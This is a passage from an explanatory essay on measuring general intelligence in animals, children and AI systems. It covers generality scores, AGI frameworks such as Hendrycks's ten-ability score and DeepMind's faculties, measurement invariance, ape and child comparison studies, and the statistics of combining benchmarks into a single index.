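The third study used published results from 10 rats. On each trial, a rat had to tell a new scent from one it had met before, and the number of scents to remember rose to about 70. The usual score for this task is the number of correct choices before the first mistake, which assumes that a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and then fails. But the rats' success depended only weakly on how many scents they had met, and their normalized generality averaged 0.28. This casts doubt on whether the task measures a fixed memory capacity. Guessing may also have flattened the curves, because a rat that chooses at random is right half the time.

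The correlation between capability and generality was close to zero (0.03) in the maze study and 0.36 among the people who took the letter series. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that generality doesn't show diminishing returns as capability rises. But this isn't a direct test of Spearman's law, which is about correlations within a group.

### Who decides what is difficult

All these results depend on how we measure difficulty. If we rate tasks by how hard people find them, multiplying two eight-digit numbers is hard and recognizing a friend's face is easy. A pocket calculator then succeeds only on hard tasks, so it has very low generality. If we instead rate tasks by how much computation they need, multiplication becomes easy and recognizing faces becomes hard. The calculator now looks like a generalist of modest ability, while a person fails an easy task and passes a hard one.

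Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. They first rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. They then rated its difficulty by how many yes-or-no questions a program would need to identify it. Changing the difficulty measure changed which program was the most capable and which was the most general, and it moved the correlation between capability and generality from −0.32 to 0.11.

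We can estimate a task's difficulty from how many people or programs solve it, but then an agent's generality again depends on which people or programs we choose. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer scales based on the task itself, such as the number of things to remember, and hope researchers will find one scale for all tasks. The C-test's scale is a candidate, but using it would bring back the problem of choosing a reference machine.

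### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the generality of AI systems and stop trying to measure their intelligence. In their view, tests of AI intelligence combine three assumptions:

- A good system can do many kinds of task.
- Some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence.
- Intelligence is a real property that explains success.

They think only the first is necessary. To illustrate, they imagine three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer aims for good results in all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it can't play polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But the example assumes that the demands are incompatible. If one ability did help with all three sports,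 looking for it would be a good strategy.

Dhar and colleagues argue more convincingly that an average hides which tasks a system fails. Two systems can have the same average score even though one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. This is a good reason to report the whole curve of success against difficulty. It also counts against their own initial definition of generality as a system's average performance across tasks.

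They then adopt the idea of spread, but their formula differs from the 2021 one and gives odd results. It measures how much the difficulty of the tasks an agent solves varies around the average. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has a spread of 3.2 instead of 0, while an agent that solves only tasks of difficulty 4 to 6 has a spread of 0.8. The second agent would count as about four times as general, although it fails all the easiest tasks.

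They also prove that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error in estimating performance by a factor of about √n. This is true of averages in general, so it supports IQ tests as much as it supports tests of generality.

Still, we can measure how broadly and reliably a system performs without first settling whether intelligence is real. Predicting how it will do on tasks outside the test is harder. Either the tested tasks must be a representative sample, or the new tasks must draw on the same abilities, in which case we again have to ask what those abilities are.

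### An AGI score with ten parts

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said something similar about GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had proposed a definition that people can check. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt ten abilities from the CHC model of human intelligence and make each worth 10% of a total score:

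| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each ability has several parts. In reasoning, for example, GPT-5 lost two of the four points for working out hidden rules, and the single point for adapting to feedback. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a conversation from the day before.

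A model can partly hide this weakness by keeping a very long text in working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. They also recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, because a system could have a total score of 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

The ten scores aren't independent, so one weakness can lower several of them. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as text rather than images. Poor vision may therefore explain some of the points GPT-5 lost on reasoning, and it also lowered the model's scores for vision and working memory.

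Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything they test, not the level of an ordinary adult. Without results from real people, we can't tell how far below 100% a typical graduate would fall. GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't mean that it had 57% of a person's intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both far behind the best models of late 2026. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

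Newer models still have uneven profiles, at least on benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall Epoch Capabilities Index but scored lower on the software engineering version, 164 to 167. The overall score would have misled someone choosing a model to write programs.

### Averages that punish weaknesses

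In an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose one system scores 0.7 on each of four abilities, and another scores 1, 1, 0.8 and 0. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.7. To calculate the geometric mean, we multiply the four scores and take the fourth root. The first system's geometric mean is also 0.7, but the second's is 0 because one of its scores is 0.

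Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places these two averages in a larger family. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

A(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, A(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p keeps falling, A(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of A(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The even system gets 0.7 for every p, so its coherence is 0.7. The uneven one gets 0.52 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or below, and its coherence is about 0.22.

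The measure gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5 when applied to Hendrycks and colleagues' profiles. Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, but this makes little difference.

Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. But two percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence, and AI systems have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

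The treatment of zeros is a bigger problem. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. Using a thousandth instead would give about 31%, and a billionth would give about 8%. Even without this adjustment, small differences near zero have large effects. Raising the uneven system's lowest score from 0 to 0.01 raises its geometric mean from 0 to 0.30.

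The result also depends on how we divide up the abilities. If we merge the uneven system's last two abilities into one, with an average score of 0.4, its profile becomes 1, 1 and 0.4. Its geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.74, although the system can do exactly what it could before. Fourati's appendix shows the reverse effect. Using geometric means within each ability as well as across abilities reduces GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every part of the ability counts equally.

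The case for a strict average is that a serious weakness limits everything else. This is plausible for memory, but less so for vision. Someone blind from birth would get zero for vision, and therefore a geometric mean of zero, but blind people clearly have general intelligence. Before penalizing a weakness heavily, researchers need evidence that it limits what else the system can do.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

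In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a framework for comparing AI systems with people without adding up the results. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

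Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers haven't seen.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

The second stage supplies the human results that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition lacks, and it puts every faculty on a common scale. But a percentile is a system's rank among people, so two systems that both outperform everyone in the sample get the same percentile even if one is far better.

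Scoring above the human median on all ten faculties is a much higher standard than being an average person, although Burnell and colleagues write that a system that did so would match at least half of the sample. If people's scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and all correlate at 0.5, only about one person in eleven is above the median on every faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. The positive manifold makes people's abilities fairly even, but a machine may need to be more even than most people to pass.

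The paper illustrates the method with three imaginary systems because Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are too patchy to score real ones. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries were open until 16 April, with results due on 1 June. Even with the new tests, a full profile would require the human sample.

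Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, because that is what people use. The tools can greatly affect the results. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 to the software around the model. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, its answers show how well it searches, not how much it remembers. As a partial solution, Burnell and colleagues suggest letting the human comparison group use the same tools.

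### Whether human abilities are the right parts

Both frameworks divide a machine's abilities into categories that psychologists developed to describe people. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have others that people lack. Language models, for example, take in text without seeing or hearing it. It isn't clear whether this should count as reading or as an easier task that skips part of what readers do.

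Researchers derived the CHC model's categories from differences between people, so the model could also overlook abilities that nearly every adult has but a machine might lack, such as recognizing a chair from an unusual angle or remembering having had breakfast. Hendrycks and colleagues include tests of common sense and everyday memory, but they had to decide to do so because correlations among human test scores can't identify every ability a machine needs.

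The categories may also fail to match how machines' abilities vary. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit CHC abilities to language models without success, which suggests such a mismatch. Their benchmarks covered only a few of those abilities, so this doesn't show that the whole CHC model fails for machines. But it does mean we can't assume that two tasks whose scores correlate in people also correlate in AI systems.

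Burnell and colleagues reply that their faculties describe what a system can accomplish, not the mechanisms inside it. This is a good answer if the profile is a checklist, because a machine that can't learn from experience or plan ahead doesn't match a person's range of abilities, however it works inside. It is a weaker answer if we use the profile to predict success on new tasks. Psychologists have studied how human abilities go together, so a person's high score for planning suggests that they will plan well in unfamiliar situations. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance in AI systems.

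## Giving animals, children and machines the same test

Two groups can answer the same questions and still get scores that don't measure the same thing. A vocabulary test from 1950 might include the word "inkwell". A teenager today could miss it despite having a larger vocabulary than a teenager in 1950 who got it right. To compare the groups' abilities, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that people with equal ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to.

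### Levels of measurement invariance

To check for invariance, psychologists add a baseline to the one-factor model:

score = τ + λ × ability + specific part

The baseline τ is the average score of people whose ability is 0, and the loading λ is the number of points that each extra unit of ability is worth. Each level of invariance keeps the requirements of the level above it in this table and adds another:

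| Level | What has to match in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests go with which ability | The general pattern of abilities |
| Metric | The loadings | How an ability relates to other things, such as income |
| Scalar | The baselines | Average ability |
| Strict | The variance of the specific parts | How widely the scores spread |

Comparing the average ability of two groups requires scalar invariance. Suppose a single ability underlies scores on three tests, and one standard deviation of it adds 10 points on puzzles, 8 on vocabulary and 6 on arithmetic. If a new generation is half a standard deviation higher in that ability, it should gain 5, 4 and 3 points. If it gains 10, 4 and 0 instead, growth in that ability can't fully explain the results.

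### The Flynn effect

Real gains between generations have been uneven in this way. If IQ scores rise by one standard deviation per generation, someone with an average score two generations ago would score about 70 on today's norms, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. It is hard to believe that half of our grandparents' generation were below that level.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five sets of scores. Three were new Dutch data, including results from the Wechsler test for adults in 1967 and 1999, and two came from earlier publications. The researchers concluded that the tests were not measurement invariant between generations. Some subtests had a uniform bias, meaning that people with the same ability got different scores depending on their generation, and the difference was the same at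 every level of ability.

Part of the change in scores must therefore come from something other than the abilities the tests were designed to measure. People may have become more used to tests, for example, or more willing to guess. Real ability may have risen too, but we can't tell from the raw scores by how much.

These comparisons involved people from the same countries, often only a decade or so apart. Machines differ from people far more. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that ability scores estimated in different populations can't properly be compared, even when they come from the same set of tests. Repeating digits is a useful memory test for people, but a simple program can copy a thousand digits, which would count as astonishing intelligence on an IQ scale.

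### Apes and two-year-olds

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, wanted to know whether humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes or have evolved special skills for learning from one another. If the difference is general, they reasoned, children should be ahead by a similar amount on every kind of problem. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. These are some of the success rates:

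| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward as its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching someone | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
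| Working out what someone is trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the general explanation. But the averages depend heavily on two short tasks. The stick task had only one trial, and without it the children would have scored 73% on physical problems and the chimpanzees 67%. The learning-by-watching task had three trials, and without it the children's lead on social problems would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20.

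Guessing also makes the physical gap look smaller. If a child knows the answer to 40% of two-choice questions and a chimpanzee knows 10%, and both guess the rest, they will score 70% and 55% on average. Subjects could succeed by chance on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. The children's advantage was still clearly larger on social problems, but guessing weakens the study's evidence that they had no advantage on physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that children may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts behind other people's actions.

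Herrmann's team later analysed how the scores correlated and found that physical and social tasks loaded on separate factors in the children but on the same factor in the chimpanzees. So the battery may lack even configural invariance between the species.

The testing conditions were also unequal. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) lists this study among nine that compared caged apes with uncaged children. The apes were aged 3 to 21, and most apes in such studies have had much less practice than children at understanding human gestures. In one of the other studies, two apes raised in human homes or similar surroundings understood pointing about as well as the children, but the researchers averaged their scores with those of the other apes.

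Herrmann and colleagues anticipated the objection that apes might be uneasy with a human tester. The apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects, and boldness was unrelated to their social scores. This addresses the worry about fear well, but it doesn't account for years of different experience. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes adult chimpanzees who spent their first two years in impoverished conditions. They did worse at reversal learning than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, although all had lived in the same place for the past six years. Early experience may have changed their ability, so a low score can be accurate for these individuals and still mislead us about their species.

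*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys given this battery did about as well as apes overall. This conflicts with the laboratory rankings that put great apes first. However, the baboons had already taken part in similar experiments, which may have helped them.

### Children in the Animal-AI Environment

The Animal-AI Environment replaces cages and human testers with a simulated three-dimensional arena. A player moves around it to collect fruit and loses points as time passes. The tasks come from research on animals. The fruit may be behind a wall, at the top of a ramp or somewhere the player can reach only by pushing a box. In a 2019 competition, developers could train AI agents with the arena's objects, but the organizers kept the 300 tasks secret.

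In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks into an online game and compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from the competition. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The best agent earned 49%. The two groups did about equally well at reaching visible fruit and choosing between rewards, but the agents fell far behind when they had to go around obstacles or remember fruit that had rolled out of sight. Both groups did poorly at using objects as tools.

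The agents also did worse on a simple navigation task when the walls and floor had unusual colours. This suggests that they had learned shortcuts that depended on familiar colours, since the colours don't affect how to reach the fruit.

Neither group had an overall advantage in preparation. The agents had trained extensively in the arena. The children had only a few practice rounds, but they had years of experience with real space and often with video games. Voudouris and colleagues gave the children twice as much time to allow for their slower reactions. Only 59 of the 107 children who provided some data finished all 40 tasks, so the final sample may overrepresent children who were persistent or good at the game.

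*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* put language models in the same arena. The 2024 study found that children did better at every level and that no language model beat the ten best agents from the competition. Models have improved enormously since then. On ARC-AGI-3, the best ones now learn unfamiliar games with fewer actions than people need, although those games don't require moving through a three-dimensional space. Testing current models in the arena could show whether they are still weak there.

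### Children and language models

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could understand simple visual changes as well as children aged three to five. In each trial, an object changed colour, size, number or orientation. The test-taker had to say what kind of change it was, describe it exactly, and then predict how it would affect another object. OpenAI's GPT-4V and o1 were good at naming the kind of change but worse at the other two steps, and they fell short of three-year-olds on changes in number and on reflections. Splitting the task into steps helps show whether a model missed the change or failed to apply it, which a single score wouldn't.

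Newer models still had serious trouble with basic vision at the start of 2026. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions that depend as little as possible on language. Adults got 94.1% right, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%. In a smaller pilot study, it scored about 20 percentage points below six-year-olds. On a line-connecting task, it scored 13%, while adults scored about 90%.

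Some of this gap may arise because the models have to answer in words. A person can trace a tangled line with a finger, but a model has to describe where it goes. The team therefore made a version in which image generators draw the answer. Some of them did better at following lines and spotting small differences, but none was reliable.

The *BabyVision* results are nearly a year old, so they shouldn't be used to judge what today's models can see. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, AI agents draw a flat's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its rooms. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had matched the human score of 0.586, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was far down the ranking. This is good evidence that models have become much better at understanding space, but less direct evidence that they can now follow a tangled line.

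Researchers have also given models a version of Gopnik's experiments with a box that lights up. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which agents built on language models could work out that any one of several objects switched the box on but, like many adults, often failed when a combination of objects was needed. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found that models did better at such tasks when they more often tested cases that could prove their guesses wrong.

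Adults' mistakes may come partly from the way researchers present the evidence. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults could choose which objects to test and decide when they had seen enough. This changed their performance substantially, and the paper attributes adults' earlier failures to passive presentation rather than a fixed limit on their ability. Passive presentation doesn't fully explain why children did better in the original experiments, because the children also watched demonstrations.

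A language model may also have been trained on descriptions of the test. Psychologists have published experiments with this kind of box since 2000, usually calling the objects that activate it "blickets". The 2026 study with adults instead used a "nexiom detector", designed to give people and models fewer familiar assumptions to rely on. A new name helps, but a model could still recognize the underlying puzzle.

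Turning an experiment into text changes the skills it requires. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a set of children's reasoning tasks for small language models, acknowledges this as its main limitation. A child has to notice which block was on the box when it lit up, while a written description gives the model this information. But a young child may misunderstand a long question that a model handles easily. A text version can therefore favour either the child or the model, depending on the task.

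### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Leavens and colleagues give an example of how the two can differ. In one study, about half of the one-year-olds pointed at out-of-reach toys without moving closer, while all ten apes moved as close as possible to food before gesturing. The researchers inferred that only humans understood that they shared common ground with the other person. But the toys were less than two metres away, and the food was six metres away. When other researchers placed food at distances more like those in the children's test, about half of 166 chimpanzees gestured without moving closer.

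Failing a test is weaker evidence that a subject lacks an ability when capable subjects often fail too. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an ape has some ability. Apes without it fail the test 90% of the time, but apes with it also fail 40% of the time because they are distracted or don't want the reward. After one failure, the chance that the ape has the ability is still 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. If a better test reduced the failure rate of capable apes to 5% and left the other rate unchanged, one failure would lower the chance to about 5%.

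The same distinction applies to machines. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in its provider's set-up than in the standard one, so the standard score understated what the model could do with suitable software.

A subject can also pass without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. In some of the tasks, the baboons could have found the food by choosing the cup nearest the experimenter's hand, without understanding anyone's intentions.

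### Comparing other minds with an ideal human

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of exaggerating what humans can do and then judging other minds by that standard. Voudouris and colleagues give two examples. Children don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are 8 to 10, though it seems easy. In another task, food moving through a tube can fall into a trap. If the trap is on top of the tube, it can't catch anything, and researchers have treated an animal that still avoids it as not understanding the problem. Some human adults avoid it too, though they know that things don't fall upwards.

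The remedy is to measure how people actually do on the same test. People score no higher than 0.586 on *Blueprint-Bench 2*, so that score is better than it looks beside the maximum of 1. In the Animal-AI Environment, the children's average was below the average pass mark, although at least six children solved every task. Without the children's results, a critic might have taken an agent's failure on any of the tasks as proof that it lacked common sense.

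Buckner's objection doesn't apply to every failure by a machine or animal. The children were much better than the 2019 agents, and *BabyVision* compared models with people who had taken the test. The result also depends on which people take the test. A chimpanzee may do as well as a two-year-old but much worse than an adult, so it isn't enough to describe either comparison as "chimpanzees against humans".

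### What a fair common test would need

*The Animal-AI Environment* calls the lack of a common platform a fundamental obstacle to comparing animals with computer models. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that animals could use the virtual arena through a joystick, a touchscreen or virtual reality, or researchers could build a real copy of it. But a crow and a robot looking for food in identical rooms would still have different eyes, bodies and reasons to look for it.

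Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each subject with itself. They could first check that it can see and reach the food and wants it, and then change only one thing, such as whether the food is hidden. Suppose a child finds visible food 95% of the time and hidden food 90% of the time, while a robot scores 60% and 57%. Hiding the food lowers both subjects' scores by about a twentieth, so the robot's lower scores probably come mainly from difficulty moving or seeing rather than remembering where the food is.

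The test would also need several versions of each task, since a dog may use smell to solve a problem that a person solves by sight. Its items would have to be new to the machines, and the instructions would have to work without words, perhaps through practice with rewards. With enough subjects of each kind, researchers could then check whether scores on the same tasks correlate in each group and whether the tasks have similar loadings and baselines. Tasks that fail this check could still be interesting, but they shouldn't count towards a common score.

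Even equal scores don't prove equal ability. They show only that two subjects do equally well on tasks like those in the test. A rat and a robot might both find the food in nine mazes out of ten, the rat by remembering where it has been and the robot by keeping its left side against a wall. If we then put the food in the middle of the maze, among walls that don't connect to the outer wall, the robot may circle the outside forever.

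If the rat and the robot kept doing equally well as the mazes changed, we would have good reason to call them equally able to find food in mazes, even if they used different methods. This is enough for someone who uses "general intelligence" to mean breadth of competence, but someone who means a particular capacity inside the mind would still need to know how each of them finds the food.

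## The case for and against a single number

Suppose researchers had a fair test for every ability they cared about. Each crow, child or language model would still end up with a list of scores, and people would still ask which of them is more intelligent overall. The argument that one number can answer this has four premises:

1. Researchers can put scores for different abilities on a common scale.
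2. There is a defensible way to weight the abilities.
3. Adding up the weighted scores loses little information.
4. The total predicts what people care about.

### When profiles cross

If one agent beats another on every test, any sensible index will put it ahead. An index that goes up whenever a score goes up can't do otherwise, whatever the weights. But when each agent wins on some tests, the weights decide. Here are three imaginary agents:

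| Agent | Memory | Planning | Equal weights | Memory counts 80% | Planning counts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 52 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 65 | 50 | 80 |

A always ranks ahead of B, but C's rank depends on how much memory counts towards the total. C comes first if memory counts for less than a third, second if it counts for between one third and two thirds, and last if it counts for more than two thirds.

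When there are many tests, two agents' profiles usually cross, meaning that each agent beats the other on at least one test. If ten normally distributed scores are uncorrelated, one agent beats the other on all ten in only one out of 512 randomly chosen pairs. If the scores all correlate at 0.5, this happens in two out of 11 pairs. A positive manifold therefore makes crossings rarer, but most pairs still cross.

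### Common scales

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that test scores usually give the order of test-takers but not the distances between them. Someone who gets six out of ten maths questions right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Psychologists fit people's IQ ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by definition. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a particular S-shaped curve relating capability to scores, but other curves can fit the data equally well and would change the distances between models.

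Even with a natural unit such as time, how large an advance looks depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, meaning that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people that long, and that Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. This update added more minutes to the time horizon than all previous progress in AI combined, but it was only 1.3 doublings.

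The choice of unit can also change a ranking. Suppose one agent can do programming tasks that take people an hour and research tasks that take them 16 hours, while another can do six-hour tasks of both kinds. The first agent has the higher average in hours (8.5 against 6), but the second has the higher average if we count doublings from one hour (2.6 against 2).

Psychologists usually put scores from different tests on a common scale by dividing each score by its standard deviation in some group, but the result depends on the group. Suppose a language model scores 10 points higher than a child on vocabulary and 10 points lower on vision. If the standard deviations among people are 5 for vocabulary and 20 for vision, the model is two standard deviations ahead on vocabulary and half a standard deviation behind on vision, so it comes out ahead overall. If the standard deviations among models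 are 20 and 5, the child comes out ahead. The points themselves may also not be comparable if the tests lack measurement invariance, meaning that they don't measure the same abilities in the same way in children and models.

### Weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their ten abilities 10% of the AGI score. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system scoring 90% on processing speed gets nine points even if it can't store memories, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. This is a good argument against equal weights, but it doesn't show which weights are right.

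In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence, as Legg and Hutter do, by success across a broad range of goals and environments. They think there is no right way to weight these goals and environments, because there are a vast number of each and no natural way to divide them up and count them. One model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be an equally plausible model that gave a very different answer. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the same difficulty, because the score depends on the choice of reference machine.

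Weights are easier to defend when they serve a stated purpose. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates how important each capability is for a work activity, raises each rating to a power s, and divides each result by their total to get the weights. Suppose an activity has a rating of 0.8 for memory and 0.4 for planning. If s is 1, memory gets two thirds of the weight, and agents B and C in the table tie. If s is 2, memory gets four fifths, and B leads by eight points. A separate setting determines how far strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another.

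An employer can justify how it weights different abilities by explaining what the job requires. But this gives a different number for each job, and a measure of general intelligence would need weights for all jobs together.

### What the total leaves out

If scores on two tests are normally distributed and correlate at r, the probability that both tests rank a randomly chosen pair in the same order is

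P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, proposed translating a correlation into the probability that, of two people, the one who scores higher on one measure also scores higher on the other. Wuensch (2015), in *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, illustrates this with Karl Pearson's height data, in which fathers' and sons' heights correlate at 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's.

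We can derive the formula from the difference between two agents' scores on each test. Across many pairs of agents, these two differences also correlate at r. If we plot them and stretch the graph until the cloud of points is round, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The pairs that the tests rank in opposite orders lie in two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r), out of a full circle of 2π. The chance of opposite rankings is therefore arccos(r)/π, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

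| Correlation | Pairs ranked alike | Where a similar correlation occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Unrelated tests |
| 0.185 | 56% | Average for cognitive abilities in animals |
| 0.3 | 60% | |
| 0.5 | 67% | Typical human test batteries |
| 0.73 | 76% | 591 language models on 12 tests |
| 0.82 | 81% | Krakauer's eight AI benchmarks |

Even when two tests have a correlation of 0.5, which psychologists regard as substantial, they rank a third of pairs of people in opposite orders. They disagree most often about people with similar scores. If two people are two standard deviations apart on the first test, the second will put them in the same order 79% of the time. If they are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, it will do so 53% of the time.

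Averaging more tests improves predictions of how individuals will rank on a new test, but only up to a limit. If all tests correlate at 0.5, the average of ten will rank two individuals in the same order as an eleventh test 74% of the time. With an unlimited number of tests, this rises only to 75%, because the eleventh test also measures something the others don't.

The formula also shows that the choice of weights matters little in a population with a strong general factor, but a lot where abilities trade off. If two tests correlate at 0.5, an equally weighted total and one that gives the first test 80% of the weight will rank 89% of pairs alike. If the tests correlate at −0.5, this falls to 74%.

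### An index that fits past scores

A total can leave out a lot and still be useful if it predicts what people want to know. Lewis considers IQ a fairly good predictor of academic achievement, job performance and even avoiding fatal accidents. How well it predicts depends on the outcome. For job performance, a recent corrected correlation is 0.22, which means that if you pick two workers at random, the one with the higher IQ will also perform better about 57% of the time.

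For AI, *One Capability or Many?* by Louis Yiven Zhu is the most direct test of a single index. It uses a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026 to examine whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, covering professional tasks, command-line work, banking procedures and the use of software tools. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. Of the 421 entries that met the study's standard for coverage, the main results use the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks. An entry is one model with one reasoning setting, so some models appear several times.

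Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Zhu then tested how many factors were larger than random data would produce. Only the first was, with an eigenvalue of 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this structural test, the battery measures one thing, and the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own. They formed a group only when Zhu extracted three factors, a number that none of the study's main criteria supported.

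The predictive test gave a different result. Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict them from the other eleven. A single average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain was small but unlikely to be chance, since the average squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Three factors also predicted the academic and other benchmarks better on average. Their advantage held only for linear methods of prediction. The single average did better with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the economic scores less well.

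These results are compatible because a second factor can be too weak to stand out among 96 entries and still improve predictions slightly. By the ranking formula, going from 77% to 81% raises the share of pairs ranked correctly from about 84% to 86%. A buyer choosing between very unequal models can ignore this difference, but it may matter when two models are close.

The study also shows that not every number that looks like a measure of general intelligence is a good one. The first of the three factors, used alone, accounted for only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores, far less than the plain average did. This is probably because the analysis had split the general variation among three overlapping factors.

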